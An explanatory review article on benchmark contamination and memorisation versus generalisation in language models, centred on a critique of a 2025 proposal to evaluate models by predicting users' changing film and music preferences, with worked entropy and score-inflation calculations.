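# Memorisation versus generalisation in language model evaluation when test preferences change over time

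## Recall, generalisation and leaked test answers

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, an ability it gets from training on an enormous body of writing. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, and publish the share that each model gets right. Most readers take this score as a sign of how the model will do on new problems, which is reasonable only if the test questions were new to the model. Often they were not, because much of the training text comes from the public web and so do many benchmarks. To avoid this problem, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, propose testing models on predicting what people will choose, because preferences change and a memorised choice goes out of date.

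A test might ask when the fourth ferry leaves if the first leaves at 6:10 and the others follow every 40 minutes. A model would earn the same mark for answering 8:10 whether it added 40 minutes three times, using a method it learned from other timetable problems, or reproduced the answer from training data that contained this exact question and its answer.

Memorisation is storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them later. Recall is answering a test question by reproducing a stored example. Generalisation is using a pattern learned from other cases to answer correctly on cases the model has not seen, as when it adds up the ferry times. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which makes it possible for the model to recall the ferry answer.

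Papers differ on where memorisation ends and generalisation begins. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses a strict test for verbatim memorisation, which gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. But models very often learn a fact without storing any document that contains it word for word. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) puts a middle category, comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning. Its example is a multiple-choice question about where someone should go to find people. A model can answer it just by associating "people" with the option "populated areas", without having stored a copy of the question or reasoning through it. Memorisation and generalisation are also not strictly opposed, since *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) points to research suggesting that memorisation may be a precondition for generalising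 well.

Experiments on very small models show the difference clearly. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained tiny models on single-digit additions and subtractions, held back the four problems that combine 5 and 7, and then tested each model on those four, ten times each. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, got all 40 answers right. Models with between 5,000 and 10.6 million weights got none right, although they answered every problem from their training data correctly. This difference barely affected overall accuracy, which was 100% for the smallest model and 98% for the others. On a separate task of storing fifty sentences about capital cities, the smallest model scored 8.2% and the rest scored 100%. The smallest model's arithmetic also generalised only narrowly. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and under 5% of subtractions. Results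 from these toy models can't establish whether large commercial models generalise, but they do show that a score may reveal little about how a model reached its answers.

### Why contamination is hard to rule out

The obvious check is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders can rarely do this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded thirteen AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

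In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word (the Olmo team has since fixed this). The researchers also found items that pose the same task in different words. There was at least one for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded duplicates.

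The same study also shows how hard it can be to separate recall from generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the held-out half. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it before the training. A model trained this way can answer unseen questions, but perhaps only those very similar to its training questions.

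When the training data is unavailable, evaluators can look for leaked answers by questioning the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a public benchmark of 500 software repairs. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to fifteen turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the reference repair or exact details of the problem text. In one case, Google's model did so from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Such recall is convincing evidence of a leak, but a lack of recall does little to rule one out. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that none of the detection methods it tried could reliably identify which part of a benchmark had been used in training.

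*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure raises a score, using 2,048 programming tasks in which the right one of four options depended on an arbitrary fact that could not be worked out by reasoning. Singh gave each task to two versions of the same model, only one of which had been trained on the missing fact. Models without the fact scored at chance, about 25%, and those trained on it scored between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher. Some of the gain remained in every case when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. These figures cannot be used directly to correct scores on ordinary benchmarks, where a model may also be able to work out the answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) offers a looser comparison for ordinary questions. Twelve models scored on average 7.4 points higher on medical exam questions they could reconstruct than on ones they could not, and the gap was 14.5 points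 when they had to answer without the multiple-choice options. Some of that gap may arise because questions that are repeated often may also be easier.

Evaluators have four usual remedies. They write new questions, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do at regular intervals. They reword old ones, which may cause a model that relies on the stored wording to answer wrongly. They alter a detail so that the right answer changes. For example, if the ferry runs every 35 minutes, the fourth leaves at 7:55, and a model that still answers 8:10 has probably recalled the original. Or they ask only about events after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines rewording with altered answers, on the reasoning that a model which works out the answer should keep it when only the wording changes and revise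 it when the meaning changes.

Each remedy is incomplete. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which remedy fails against them. Keeping a question secret gives little protection if its source document is public, and a question written after the cutoff may still follow a template the model has met thousands of times. New questions can also leak, because people soon copy new benchmarks across repositories and discussion forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) observes. New questions may also be flawed. OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to replace the leaked one, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

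### Recall from the weights and recall from the prompt

All these remedies concern what the model took in during training. The answer can also appear in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) calls knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge in the prompt contextual. If the tester prints some solved timetable problems above the ferry question, including the ferry question itself, the model can copy "8:10" from a few lines up even if the question never appeared in its training data. This is normal in tests about people's choices, where a prompt that lists what someone bought last year makes it easy for the model to name the same thing again.

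Information in the prompt can also conflict with what a model learned in training, and Augenstein notes that models often ignore such information. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from conflicts within the prompt, where two passages contradict each other, and from conflicts within the weights, where rewording the question changes the model's answer.

Models that fail to use the prompt do not always fall back on a stored answer, so testers cannot measure these failures by counting stored answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, kept the structure of the text, and asked the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models were 6.5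 to 8.1 points less accurate with the invented version, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers about that version repeated the real-world fact. Familiar material evidently helps a model in some way other than supplying the answer, so the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material is a poor measure of recall.

### An experiment with flipped labels

A more direct way to separate a stored pattern from inference is to use a test where the two lead to different answers. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did this with eight familiar classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative or which topic a question belongs to. Each prompt began with between 24 and 100 worked examples, depending on the task, all with their labels swapped, so "a great movie" was labelled "negative" and "terrible film" was labelled "positive".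 The prompt then gave a new review containing the words "a smile on your face". A model that follows the association it formed in training answers "positive", while one that infers the rule from the examples answers "negative".

Wen and colleagues tested OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers release copies saved at many points during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. This let them repeat the test on the same model as it developed. With the ordinary labels, accuracy was high and steady throughout, so the models had no trouble reading the reviews. With flipped labels, accuracy swung, and a saved copy that followed the examples could be followed shortly afterwards by one that went back to the trained association. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the small models consistently kept to the trained association while the large ones often followed the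 examples, which is roughly the reverse of what Barron and White saw in their toy models.

The team also tested for copying from the prompt. In one series, every worked example had the same answer, say 83, but the new problem had a different one, so a model could either do the algebra or repeat 83. In another, the answers to simple sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could continue the count instead of adding. On these sums, the larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

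The flipped labels may not measure recall in the strict sense. The link between smiling and a positive review is a pattern drawn from a great many texts, so a model that follows it is not reproducing one stored example. The experiment does show whether old learning or new evidence decides the answer. Results on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43 across the saved copies, and results on film reviews and on topics hardly correlated at all. A model that infers the rule in one task may therefore not do so in another, which is a reason for caution about single tests.

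### What a preference test asks

The correct answer in a preference test depends on the person, unlike a ferry's departure time, which is the same for everyone. The model receives some facts about a person, or a record of their past choices, and must predict their next choice or answer. The tester then compares the prediction with what the person actually did. The data comes from recommendation datasets, survey panels and conversations with AI assistants.

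Recommendation datasets record what people watched, bought, rated or listened to. The best known, MovieLens-1M, contains a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 users, along with each user's gender, age and occupation. A similar dataset from the music service last.fm covers the listening of nearly 1,000 people. Saha and Choudhury used both of these fixed datasets, which are published collections of past choices that no longer change. One of their sample requests is for ten films, chosen from a list of candidates, for self-employed women aged 25 to 30 who have watched *Titanic* and *Pather Panchali*.

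Survey panels ask the same people the same questions several times, sometimes years apart. A researcher can give a model someone's background and earlier answers and ask it to predict a later one. Panels make it easy to see when an answer has changed, but the person may not have changed their mind. They may have answered carelessly or wavered between two options they like about equally.

Conversations with an AI assistant are less orderly. People mention what they like in passing, correct the assistant, or pick one of two suggested replies, so a tester has to infer what they prefer and when that preference began. These conversations cover topics that no questionnaire writer would think to include, but they seldom contain the same question twice.

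A model can recall a user's preferences in all of these cases, either from its weights or from the prompt. Published film ratings can enter training data as easily as a benchmark can, and the weights may then hold both the user's early and late choices. A conversation history is usually private, but the tester has to include it in the prompt, which gives the model the person's old preferences.

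## The proposal to test models by predicting what people choose

Saha and Choudhury published their proposal in July 2025, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Most of it concerns the broader question of how to fairly test generalisation in a model that has learned from nearly everything people have written. They devote two sentences of the discussion to the point that memorisation fails when preferences change. This discussion follows an experiment on films and music, which they designed to test other parts of the argument and which gives almost no information about changing preferences.

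### Why they would test behaviour instead of knowledge

Saha and Choudhury start from the training data. Nearly all text online records something a person did at a certain moment, such as answering a forum question, reviewing a restaurant or fixing a piece of code. They therefore describe each item of training data as one user's behaviour at a given time in a given context, where the context is everything users have done up to then. On this view, a model that learns to predict the next word in such records is learning to predict people, and evaluators should test how well it does this. Exam questions and maths problems instead test it on specific tasks it was not trained for.

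They also worry about the supply of public human text, which is growing slowly. They cite a projection that developers will have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or even earlier. After that, nobody can promise that a test is new. The data for the later stages of training is usually private, which makes leaks harder to detect. They do not expect synthetic questions to solve the problem.

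According to the proposal, memorisation is not good enough even when a model performs well on the tasks that matter, because nobody can list all the problems the model will meet, so nobody can tell where it would fail. The world also changes, so a memorising model would have to keep memorising indefinitely.

The rest of the case is philosophical. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that it was not hard to devise rules for playing passable chess, and asked whether a computer could do well at imitating a person. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", words that have a use only because the two are building something. Saha and Choudhury conclude that it is much harder to solve a problem as one specific person would than as anyone would. They regard the ability to mimic individual users as the strongest measure of generalisation.

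By Saha and Choudhury's definition, an exam answer also counts as behaviour, because a person wrote it at a certain moment, and their claim about training gives no reason to exclude it. More importantly, whether an answer depends on the person has nothing to do with whether the model has seen it. A model may have memorised a published list of one man's film ratings, although they are specific to him. A question about a ferry timetable with a newly altered interval has the same answer for everyone, but a model cannot recall that answer. Saha and Choudhury therefore need a further reason to think that individual choices are hard to memorise, and the only one they offer is that preferences change.

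### Two sentences about change

In a passage labelled "Dynamicity", Saha and Choudhury write that individual preferences change over time, and that "a model can't blatantly memorize each user's behavior" and still predict well. Suppose a woman gave war films high ratings in March and the model stored those ratings in training. By November she has tired of war films and watches comedies. A model that relies on the March ratings will suggest a war film. To suggest a comedy, it would have to infer the change from something else, such as her more recent choices or the way tastes like hers usually develop.

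This test works only if the model has memorised nothing from after March, because otherwise it can recall the November ratings instead of predicting them. This is a real risk, as GPT-4o had memorised part of MovieLens-1M. The tester must also score the prediction against the November ratings alone, because a score that credits anything the woman ever liked will also reward the outdated answer. Such changes in preference must also be common. If most people want the same things in November as in March, a model can do well by recalling everyone's March preferences.

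### Three cases

Saha and Choudhury sort tasks by how far the right answer depends on who is choosing. In what they call the weakest case, it depends only on the context. Their examples include GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the average case, the answer depends on a person's group but not on which member of the group is choosing, as in tests of what a model knows about different cultures. In the strongest case, such as recommending films, two members of the same group may choose differently, and the model has to predict each individual's choice. They consider these tasks the best tests of generalisation.

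In the proposal, a "proxy" is a feature that marks out a group. It may be something statisticians record, such as age or country, or something informal, such as loving dogs. A proxy is meaningful if knowing that someone has it makes their behaviour more predictable than knowing that they belong to a random group of the same size. Groups can fall anywhere on a continuum from one person to the whole human population.

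### Entropy, cross-entropy and the gap between them

To measure how well a model uses such information, they compare two quantities. Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of choices is. Suppose that the members of a group each choose one of four films, and that 50% choose film A, 25% choose B, and 12.5% each choose C and D. Learning that someone made a choice with probability *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so the rarer the choice, the more bits. That comes to 1 bit for A, 2 bits for B and 3 bits each for C and D. Entropy is the average over the group:

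0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

It would be 0 if everyone chose the same film and 2 bits if all four were equally popular.

Cross-entropy is the same kind of average, except that the bits come from the model's probabilities while the weights remain the true ones. If *p* stands for the true probability of each choice and *q* for the model's, the two formulas are:

entropy = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

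cross-entropy = Σ *p* log₂(1/*q*)

A model that gives each of the four films a probability of 25% assigns 2 bits to every choice, so its cross-entropy is 2 bits. The 0.25-bit gap between 2 and 1.75 arises because the model's probabilities don't reflect which films are more popular. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly.

In Saha and Choudhury's framework, a model generalises better the smaller this gap is on average across groups. They plot entropy on the horizontal axis and cross-entropy on the vertical axis, so a perfect model's points would lie on the diagonal. They expected real models to stay close to the diagonal at high entropy, which they associate with broad groups. At low entropy, where predictions have to be more specific, they expected the curve to level off or rise. They call the point where the curve turns its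 "inflection point", and they take a model to generalise better if it reaches this point at a lower entropy.

However, this measure does not separate recall from generalisation. A model that had memorised the published viewing figures would have a gap of zero, and so would one that had worked out the group's tastes. The proposal therefore relies entirely on the argument about change to distinguish the two.

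### The film and music experiment

The experiment used subsets of MovieLens-1M and the last.fm listening records. From MovieLens, Saha and Choudhury removed users whose occupation was "other" and kept only combinations of age, gender and occupation with at least 30 users. From last.fm, they kept listeners in Europe, the United Kingdom, North America and South America who had at least 5,000 recorded interactions.

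They constructed each film question as follows:

1. Draw a history of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 films at random from the whole catalogue.
2. Find every user who has watched at least 60% of that history and, where the question specifies an age, gender or occupation, also fits that description. Stop if there are fewer than three such users.
3. Draw 25 candidate films that nobody in this group has watched, and 25 that at least one member has watched, leaving out the films in the history.
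4. Shuffle the 50 candidates and ask the model for a ranked list of ten.
5. Compare the list with how often members of the group chose each candidate.

The music questions followed the same procedure. Each prompt gave a history, demographic details, or both. One sample prompt describes a male clerical worker aged 25 to 34 who has watched five films, including *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Marathon Man*, and asks for the next ten he should watch. The candidates include *The Matrix*, *Gaslight* and *Carnosaur*.

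Each domain had about 5,000 prompts. The models were GPT-4o, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. All three date from 2024 and better models have long since replaced them, so what the results show about model ability is of historical interest. A baseline picked ten candidates at random. Part of the method's appeal is its low cost, which comes from reusing existing data. The GPT runs cost about 192 dollars in total, and the Llama runs took around 18 hours on two graphics cards.

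The cross-entropy formula requires a probability for each candidate, but the model gave only a ranked list of ten. Saha and Choudhury therefore sorted the 50 true probabilities from highest to lowest and assigned the top ten to the model's picks, in order. They assigned the remaining values to the other 40 candidates in order of true popularity. They acknowledge that this gives an optimistic estimate.

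The four films from earlier show how optimistic it can be. Suppose the model names only its first choice and the same procedure fills in the rest.

| Model's pick | Probabilities filled in for A, B, C and D | Cross-entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.75 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.25, 0.5, 0.125, 0.125 | 2 bits | 0.25 bits |
| C | 0.25, 0.125, 0.5, 0.125 | 2.25 bits | 0.5 bits |

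A model that picks A gets a perfect score even if it can't rank B, C and D. A model that picks B scores no better than one that rates all four films as equally likely, whether it gave B a probability near 1 or only slightly more than the other films. The method measures the ranking of the picks but not the model's confidence in them.

Half of the real candidates also have a true probability of zero, because nobody in the group watched them. Whenever one of a model's ten picks is among these films, the procedure gives a probability of zero to some film that people did watch, and the cross-entropy becomes infinite. Saha and Choudhury must have replaced the zeros with some small number to get finite curves. They do not mention this number in their account of the method, and its size would strongly affect how much each bad pick raises the cross-entropy.

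### Results

On films, all three language models reached their inflection points at much lower entropies than the random baseline did. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini with every type of prompt, and both stayed fairly close to the diagonal. Llama was only slightly better than chance. Adding demographic details to prompts with a history helped, lowering the inflection points.

With demographic details alone, the film curves almost followed the diagonal. Saha and Choudhury interpret low entropy as a sign of a small group. On that interpretation, the models could predict broad groups, but as the groups shrank, the predictions stopped improving and then got worse. They conclude that the models would not be good at modelling individuals. Cross-entropy also rose when the prompt contained more history or combined several demographic details, which they attribute to the models using the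 context poorly.

All the models did much worse on music. Their curves departed from the diagonal with every type of prompt. GPT-4o was still the best, and Llama was close to the random baseline. Saha and Choudhury suggest that music is harder to predict because people consume more songs than films, or because gender, country and continent may be the wrong details for predicting what they listen to.

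The ranking of the models is plausible, but the inflection points are less reliable. To draw the curves, Saha and Choudhury sorted the results into 200 bins by entropy, took a rolling average with a window of 30 and fitted a fourth-degree polynomial. Such a polynomial turns somewhere whatever the data, and even the random baseline has an inflection point. Some curves are also based on little data. Only 77 film prompts gave demographic details without a history, which is too few to fill 200 bins, and only 17 gave a history of 20 films, presumably because few groups of three or more users had watched 12 of 20 films drawn at random.

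The link between low entropy and small groups is also doubtful, at least for films. MovieLens users rate a film once, so in a group of three, each of the 25 watched candidates has one, two or three viewers. Their popularity varies so little that the entropy can't fall below about 4.4 bits, close to the maximum of 4.64 for 25 films. In a group of thousands, one candidate may have hundreds of times as many viewers as another, which lowers the entropy. If the true distribution is a plain count of viewers, as the published algorithm suggests, the smallest groups are at the high end of the entropy axis. Music may be different, because one person can play the same song hundreds of times.

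This would undermine the main finding on films, since a curve that bends upward at low entropy would not show that models fail on small groups. It would also help explain why cross-entropy rose with longer histories. A longer history usually leaves a smaller group, whose choices have a higher entropy, so even a perfect model would have a higher cross-entropy.

Another problem is that the only baseline was chance. When the group is broad, somebody in it has watched almost every well-known film, so the 25 unwatched candidates tend to be obscure. A model can then separate many of the watched films from the unwatched ones just by knowing which titles are famous. That may be why the prompts with demographic details alone looked so easy. Without a baseline that always picks the most popular candidates, the results can't establish that the details about age or occupation helped the models much.

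### Whether the experiment bears on change

MovieLens records the date of each rating, but the algorithm does not use the dates. It draws the history at random, so a film that the prompt lists as already watched may be one that the group's members watched last. The model is asked what the user should watch next, but the score counts everything the group watched outside that history, including films they watched before those in the history.

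The targets therefore pool choices across time. If a listener played metal for two years and then switched to folk, both count as correct, and a model that names only metal scores no worse than one that names only folk. This means the method can't mark an outdated answer as wrong. It also can't measure the persistence baseline, the accuracy of predicting that a person's last known answer still holds, because the candidates never include films from the person's history. Excluding those films prevents a model from scoring by copying titles from the prompt, but it doesn't prevent recall from the weights.

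The experiment also does not test predictions about individuals. Even the smallest group has three members, and the score depends on what they watched collectively. The prompt describes a single user who has watched all the films in the history, but the group consists of people who watched at least 60% of them, so possibly nobody in the group fits the description. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of tests built on economic games and surveys, distinguishes predicting what an individual will do from predicting how a population's behaviour is distributed. Saha and Choudhury's argument about change concerns individual behaviour, but their experiment measures predictions of how behaviour is distributed in small populations.

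The three types of prompt also do not match the three cases that Saha and Choudhury pair them with. They treat prompts with demographic details alone as the weakest case, but they define the weakest case as one where the group makes no difference, and these prompts ask specifically about a group. They treat prompts with a history alone as the strongest case and prompts with both a history and demographic details as the average case, so adding information about the user moves a prompt further from the individual. When they discuss the results, however, they describe prompts with a history and all demographic details as the strongest case. By their definitions, all three types are closest to the average case, because each asks what a group of people tends to choose.

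Saha and Choudhury argue that change prevents memorisation, but they do not measure whether it does. To measure this, they would have needed to know when each choice was made, find people whose choices had really changed, and check whether the models named the old choice or the new one. *HorizonBench* (2026) comes closer, with six months of simulated conversations in which life events change a user's preferences.

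They state several limits, though not this one. They studied only films and music, in English and in Latin script, with three models, two of which are closed and charge for access. They assume that large samples reveal the true distribution of people's behaviour, which may not hold if behaviour is chaotic, and the two datasets may be too small to estimate that distribution for a country or the world. They regret the lack of datasets that combine more complex behaviour with demographic details. They also warn against reading the work as an endorsement of stereotypes, since they do not believe that people in the same demographic group behave alike.

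### Later work on the same questions

Later studies with methods that are easier to interpret support the conclusion that models predict groups better than individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a full description of each participant and compared its predictions with the participants' 108,160 answers to 133 questions. The model's average prediction for each question correlated well with the average human answer (0.77). But with those averages subtracted, its predictions explained only 4.4% of the remaining differences between people.

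The result depended heavily on the question. On ten questions about which policies a person supports, 55.7% of the variation around the average answers came from how that person responds to that particular question, and the model captured 13.4 percentage points of this. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the share was 49.7%, and the model captured only 0.4 points. A model may therefore score respectably on a preference test almost entirely by knowing what people in general prefer, which it could have memorised and which may barely change when individuals do.

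Training models for this task can improve their predictions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents a model called Chiron and tests it in 29 areas of behaviour by withholding some of a person's answers for it to predict. In familiar areas, Chiron's average accuracy for people it had not trained on was 0.522, against 0.389 to 0.425 for four other models. In four areas left out of its prediction training, mainly personality questionnaires, its accuracy was 0.391, against 0.312 to 0.370. Chiron therefore generalised better to new people than to new kinds of question, and a single score for "behaviour prediction" would not show this difference.

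In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang propose a more informative comparison than the random baseline. They train ordinary machine learning models on increasing amounts of data about a task and find how much data those models need to predict as accurately as the language model. If they need 500 observations, the language model's prior knowledge is worth 500 observations. They call this number the equivalent sample size. It measures how much useful knowledge a language model brings from training, but not whether the model stored it as examples or as patterns.

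*Vela* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tests the idea that behaviour prediction is the basic skill behind everything else a language model does, though it does not cite the 2025 proposal. Xiao, Sun and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion weights on tasks drawn from the records of 100,000 social media users. The model saw roughly the first two-thirds of a stretch of someone's activity, and in many of the tasks it had to predict what that person did afterwards. Its average score on five general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and science, rose by 4 points.

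Much of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model rather than from the behaviour records, which weakens it as support for Saha and Choudhury. A much larger model had written the answers that the smaller model trained on. When Xiao and colleagues used about 9,400 answers that the smaller model had generated itself, its average on the general benchmarks did not change. With only half as many answers from the larger model, the average rose by 1.6 points.

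The results are also mixed on whether behaviour prediction can stand in for tests of general ability. The six models without this special training ranked in the same order on the team's own behaviour benchmark as on the average of the general benchmarks. However, the team's benchmark also asks for summaries and explanations, which another model grades. On a separate test of predicting users' real purchases, the same six scored between 41.7 and 45.5, and a model with 397 billion weights did worse than the one with 35 billion. Predicting these purchases seems to depend on something other than the abilities that usually separate stronger models from weaker ones, or else the purchases are mostly unpredictable from the record.

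*HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of whether the model was trained on the user's data from the effect of whether the choice comes after the training period, which the film and music experiment does not do. It uses Amazon reviews from about 54 million users, with a cutoff in 2020, and does not cite Saha and Choudhury either. SASRec, a conventional recommendation model, ranked the user's next product in its top ten 34.1% of the time for users in its training data. This fell to 26.2% for new users in the same period and to 6.2% for familiar users after the cutoff.

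The passage of time hurt the model far more than a change of user. Goel and colleagues attribute this to new products. SASRec identifies products by number, so it has no information about those that appeared after its training. A person whose taste in shoes has stayed the same will still buy shoes that did not exist in 2019, and the model will miss them. Old choices going out of date would also produce this pattern, so a drop in accuracy over time can't be used to measure how much people's preferences have changed.

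## How much a remembered answer is worth after preferences change

Saha and Choudhury argue that changing preferences protect a test from recall. The amount of protection depends on how many memorised choices are still right when the test takes place. The arithmetic below gives a rough idea, but its numbers are invented and the model is only an illustration, since real people and language models behave less neatly.

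Suppose a tester asks a language model what each of a large number of people would choose today. The model's weights hold old answers for some of these people, and it repeats the old answer whenever it has one. For everyone else it relies on group prediction, which means predicting a person's choice from what similar people choose, without any record of that person. The score then depends on three quantities:

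- *s* is the chance that an old answer still holds.
- *g* is the accuracy of group prediction.
- *m* is the share of test people whose old answers the model has stored and uses.

accuracy = *ms* + (1 − *m*)*g*

A model with no stored answers would score *g*, so recall from the weights inflates the score by *m*(*s* − *g*).

Let *g* be 0.40 and *m* be 0.10. If nobody's preference has changed, *s* is 1 and the model scores 46%, an inflation of 6 points. If 15% of people have changed, *s* is 0.85 and the inflation is 4.5 points. When *s* falls to 0.40, an old answer is right as often as group prediction, and the inflation is zero. Below that, recall lowers the score. At *s* = 0.20 the model scores 38%, 2 points worse than if it had stored nothing.

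Change therefore removes a fraction (1 − *s*)/(1 − *g*) of the original inflation, which is a quarter when *s* is 0.85 and *g* is 0.40. This fraction does not depend on *m*. If the model had stored answers for half the test people, the same amount of change would cut the inflation from 30 points to 22.5, which is still enough to make the score useless as a measure of generalisation. Change removes a larger fraction of the inflation when group prediction is more accurate. At *g* = 0.70, the same 15% rate of change would remove half.

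The formula assumes that group prediction is equally accurate for people whose answers the model has stored and for everyone else. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), a study of leaked benchmark questions, found that inflation is severe when the leaked questions are hard. In a preference test, the hard cases are people with unusual tastes. If group prediction is right for only 10% of the people whose answers the model has stored, the inflation at *s* = 0.85 is 7.5 points instead of 4.5. The formula also assumes that the model has not stored people's later answers.

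### How the value falls over time

To add time, suppose there are *K* equally likely options and that each month a person has a chance *r* of switching to one of the others at random. An old answer that holds this month will still hold next month with probability 1 − *r*. If the person has moved away from it, they return to it with probability *r*/(*K* − 1). Applying this month after month gives the chance that the answer holds after *t* months:

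*s*(*t*) = 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − *rK*/(*K* − 1))^*t*

With five options, a 5% chance of switching each month, and *g* and *m* as before, the old answer loses its value as follows.

| Age of the stored answer | Chance that it still holds | Inflation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 6.0 points |
| 3 months | 86% | 4.6 points |
| 6 months | 74% | 3.4 points |
| 12 months | 57% | 1.7 points |
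| 24 months | 37% | −0.3 points |
| 36 months | 28% | −1.2 points |

The chance that a remembered answer is still correct falls to 40% after about 21 months, at which point recall stops helping. It never falls below 20%, because someone who switches at random among five options will be back at the old one a fifth of the time.

This calculation keeps *g* at 0.40, which requires up-to-date information about what similar people choose. A language model may know about the group only from the same old training data. If 40% of the group chose its favourite option at the start and everyone switches at the same random rate, only about 29% will still choose it after a year, so group prediction gets worse along with recall. The inflation after a year is then 2.8 points instead of 1.7, and it shrinks towards zero without becoming negative. Remembering outdated answers therefore lowers the score only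 when the model could have used more recent information.

A single switching rate is also unrealistic. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) estimates how long each kind of fact in an AI system's memory lasts before a meaningfully different value replaces it. For example, a blood pressure reading of 120/80 becomes outdated if the next reading is 145/95, but not if the next is close to 120/80. How long preferences last probably varies too. Suppose half of the test people never change and the other half have a 10% chance of switching each month, so that the average is still 5%. After a year, 68% of the old answers hold instead of 57%, and the figure never drops below 60%. With *g* at 0.40, recall would keep inflating the score however long the tester waited.

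### Copying the last answer as a baseline

When the prompt lists people's earlier choices, a model can score *s* just by copying each person's last choice, regardless of what it memorised in training. This score is the persistence baseline. If 85% of preferences have stayed the same, a model that scores 85% may only have copied, and one that scores 80% would have done better by copying. A high score is therefore not evidence of generalisation unless the tester also reports the persistence baseline.

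Persistence, which predicts that last month's value will hold, can be hard to beat on average and still miss most of a large change. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, used a language model to simulate households and reconstruct official indices of consumer confidence. Over 147 months of the US index, persistence had an average error of 3.26 points, not much worse than their own system's 2.94. In the ten months with the largest movements, however, persistence and the best statistical methods captured at most 8% of the movement, while the simulation captured 46%. Those months make up only 7% of the period, so they have little effect on the average error. The national index can stay level while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so persistence may work less well for individuals.

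Recent information is usually a better guide than an average over the whole past. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested this on the accuracy of 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions. Predicting that a model's accuracy would stay at last year's level, known as a persistence baseline, gave errors about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years. With monthly data the errors were about a fifth smaller, and every forecasting method that used the pattern over time did better still. A persistence baseline is therefore stricter than one based on a person's average past behaviour, but a method that learns the pattern of change can beat it.

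Copying also works much less well on new questions, at least when the task is to predict a population's average answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a language model with a method that reused the results of the most similar question from the 2025 survey. On 22 new questions asked in 2026, the model's predicted average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real ones, against 0.22 for the reused results. The matching was crude, though, because it relied on shared words and used a question about attending religious services as the match for questions about how often people travel.

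### Learning from data that goes out of date

Theorists have studied this problem for decades under the name of drift. A learner that uses only recent data has too few examples, but older examples may no longer apply. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) splits the error into a statistical part, which shrinks as the learner uses more past data, and a drift part, which comes from the age of that data. For example, a service estimating which film genres a group currently likes has to choose between last month's few records and ten years of older ones.

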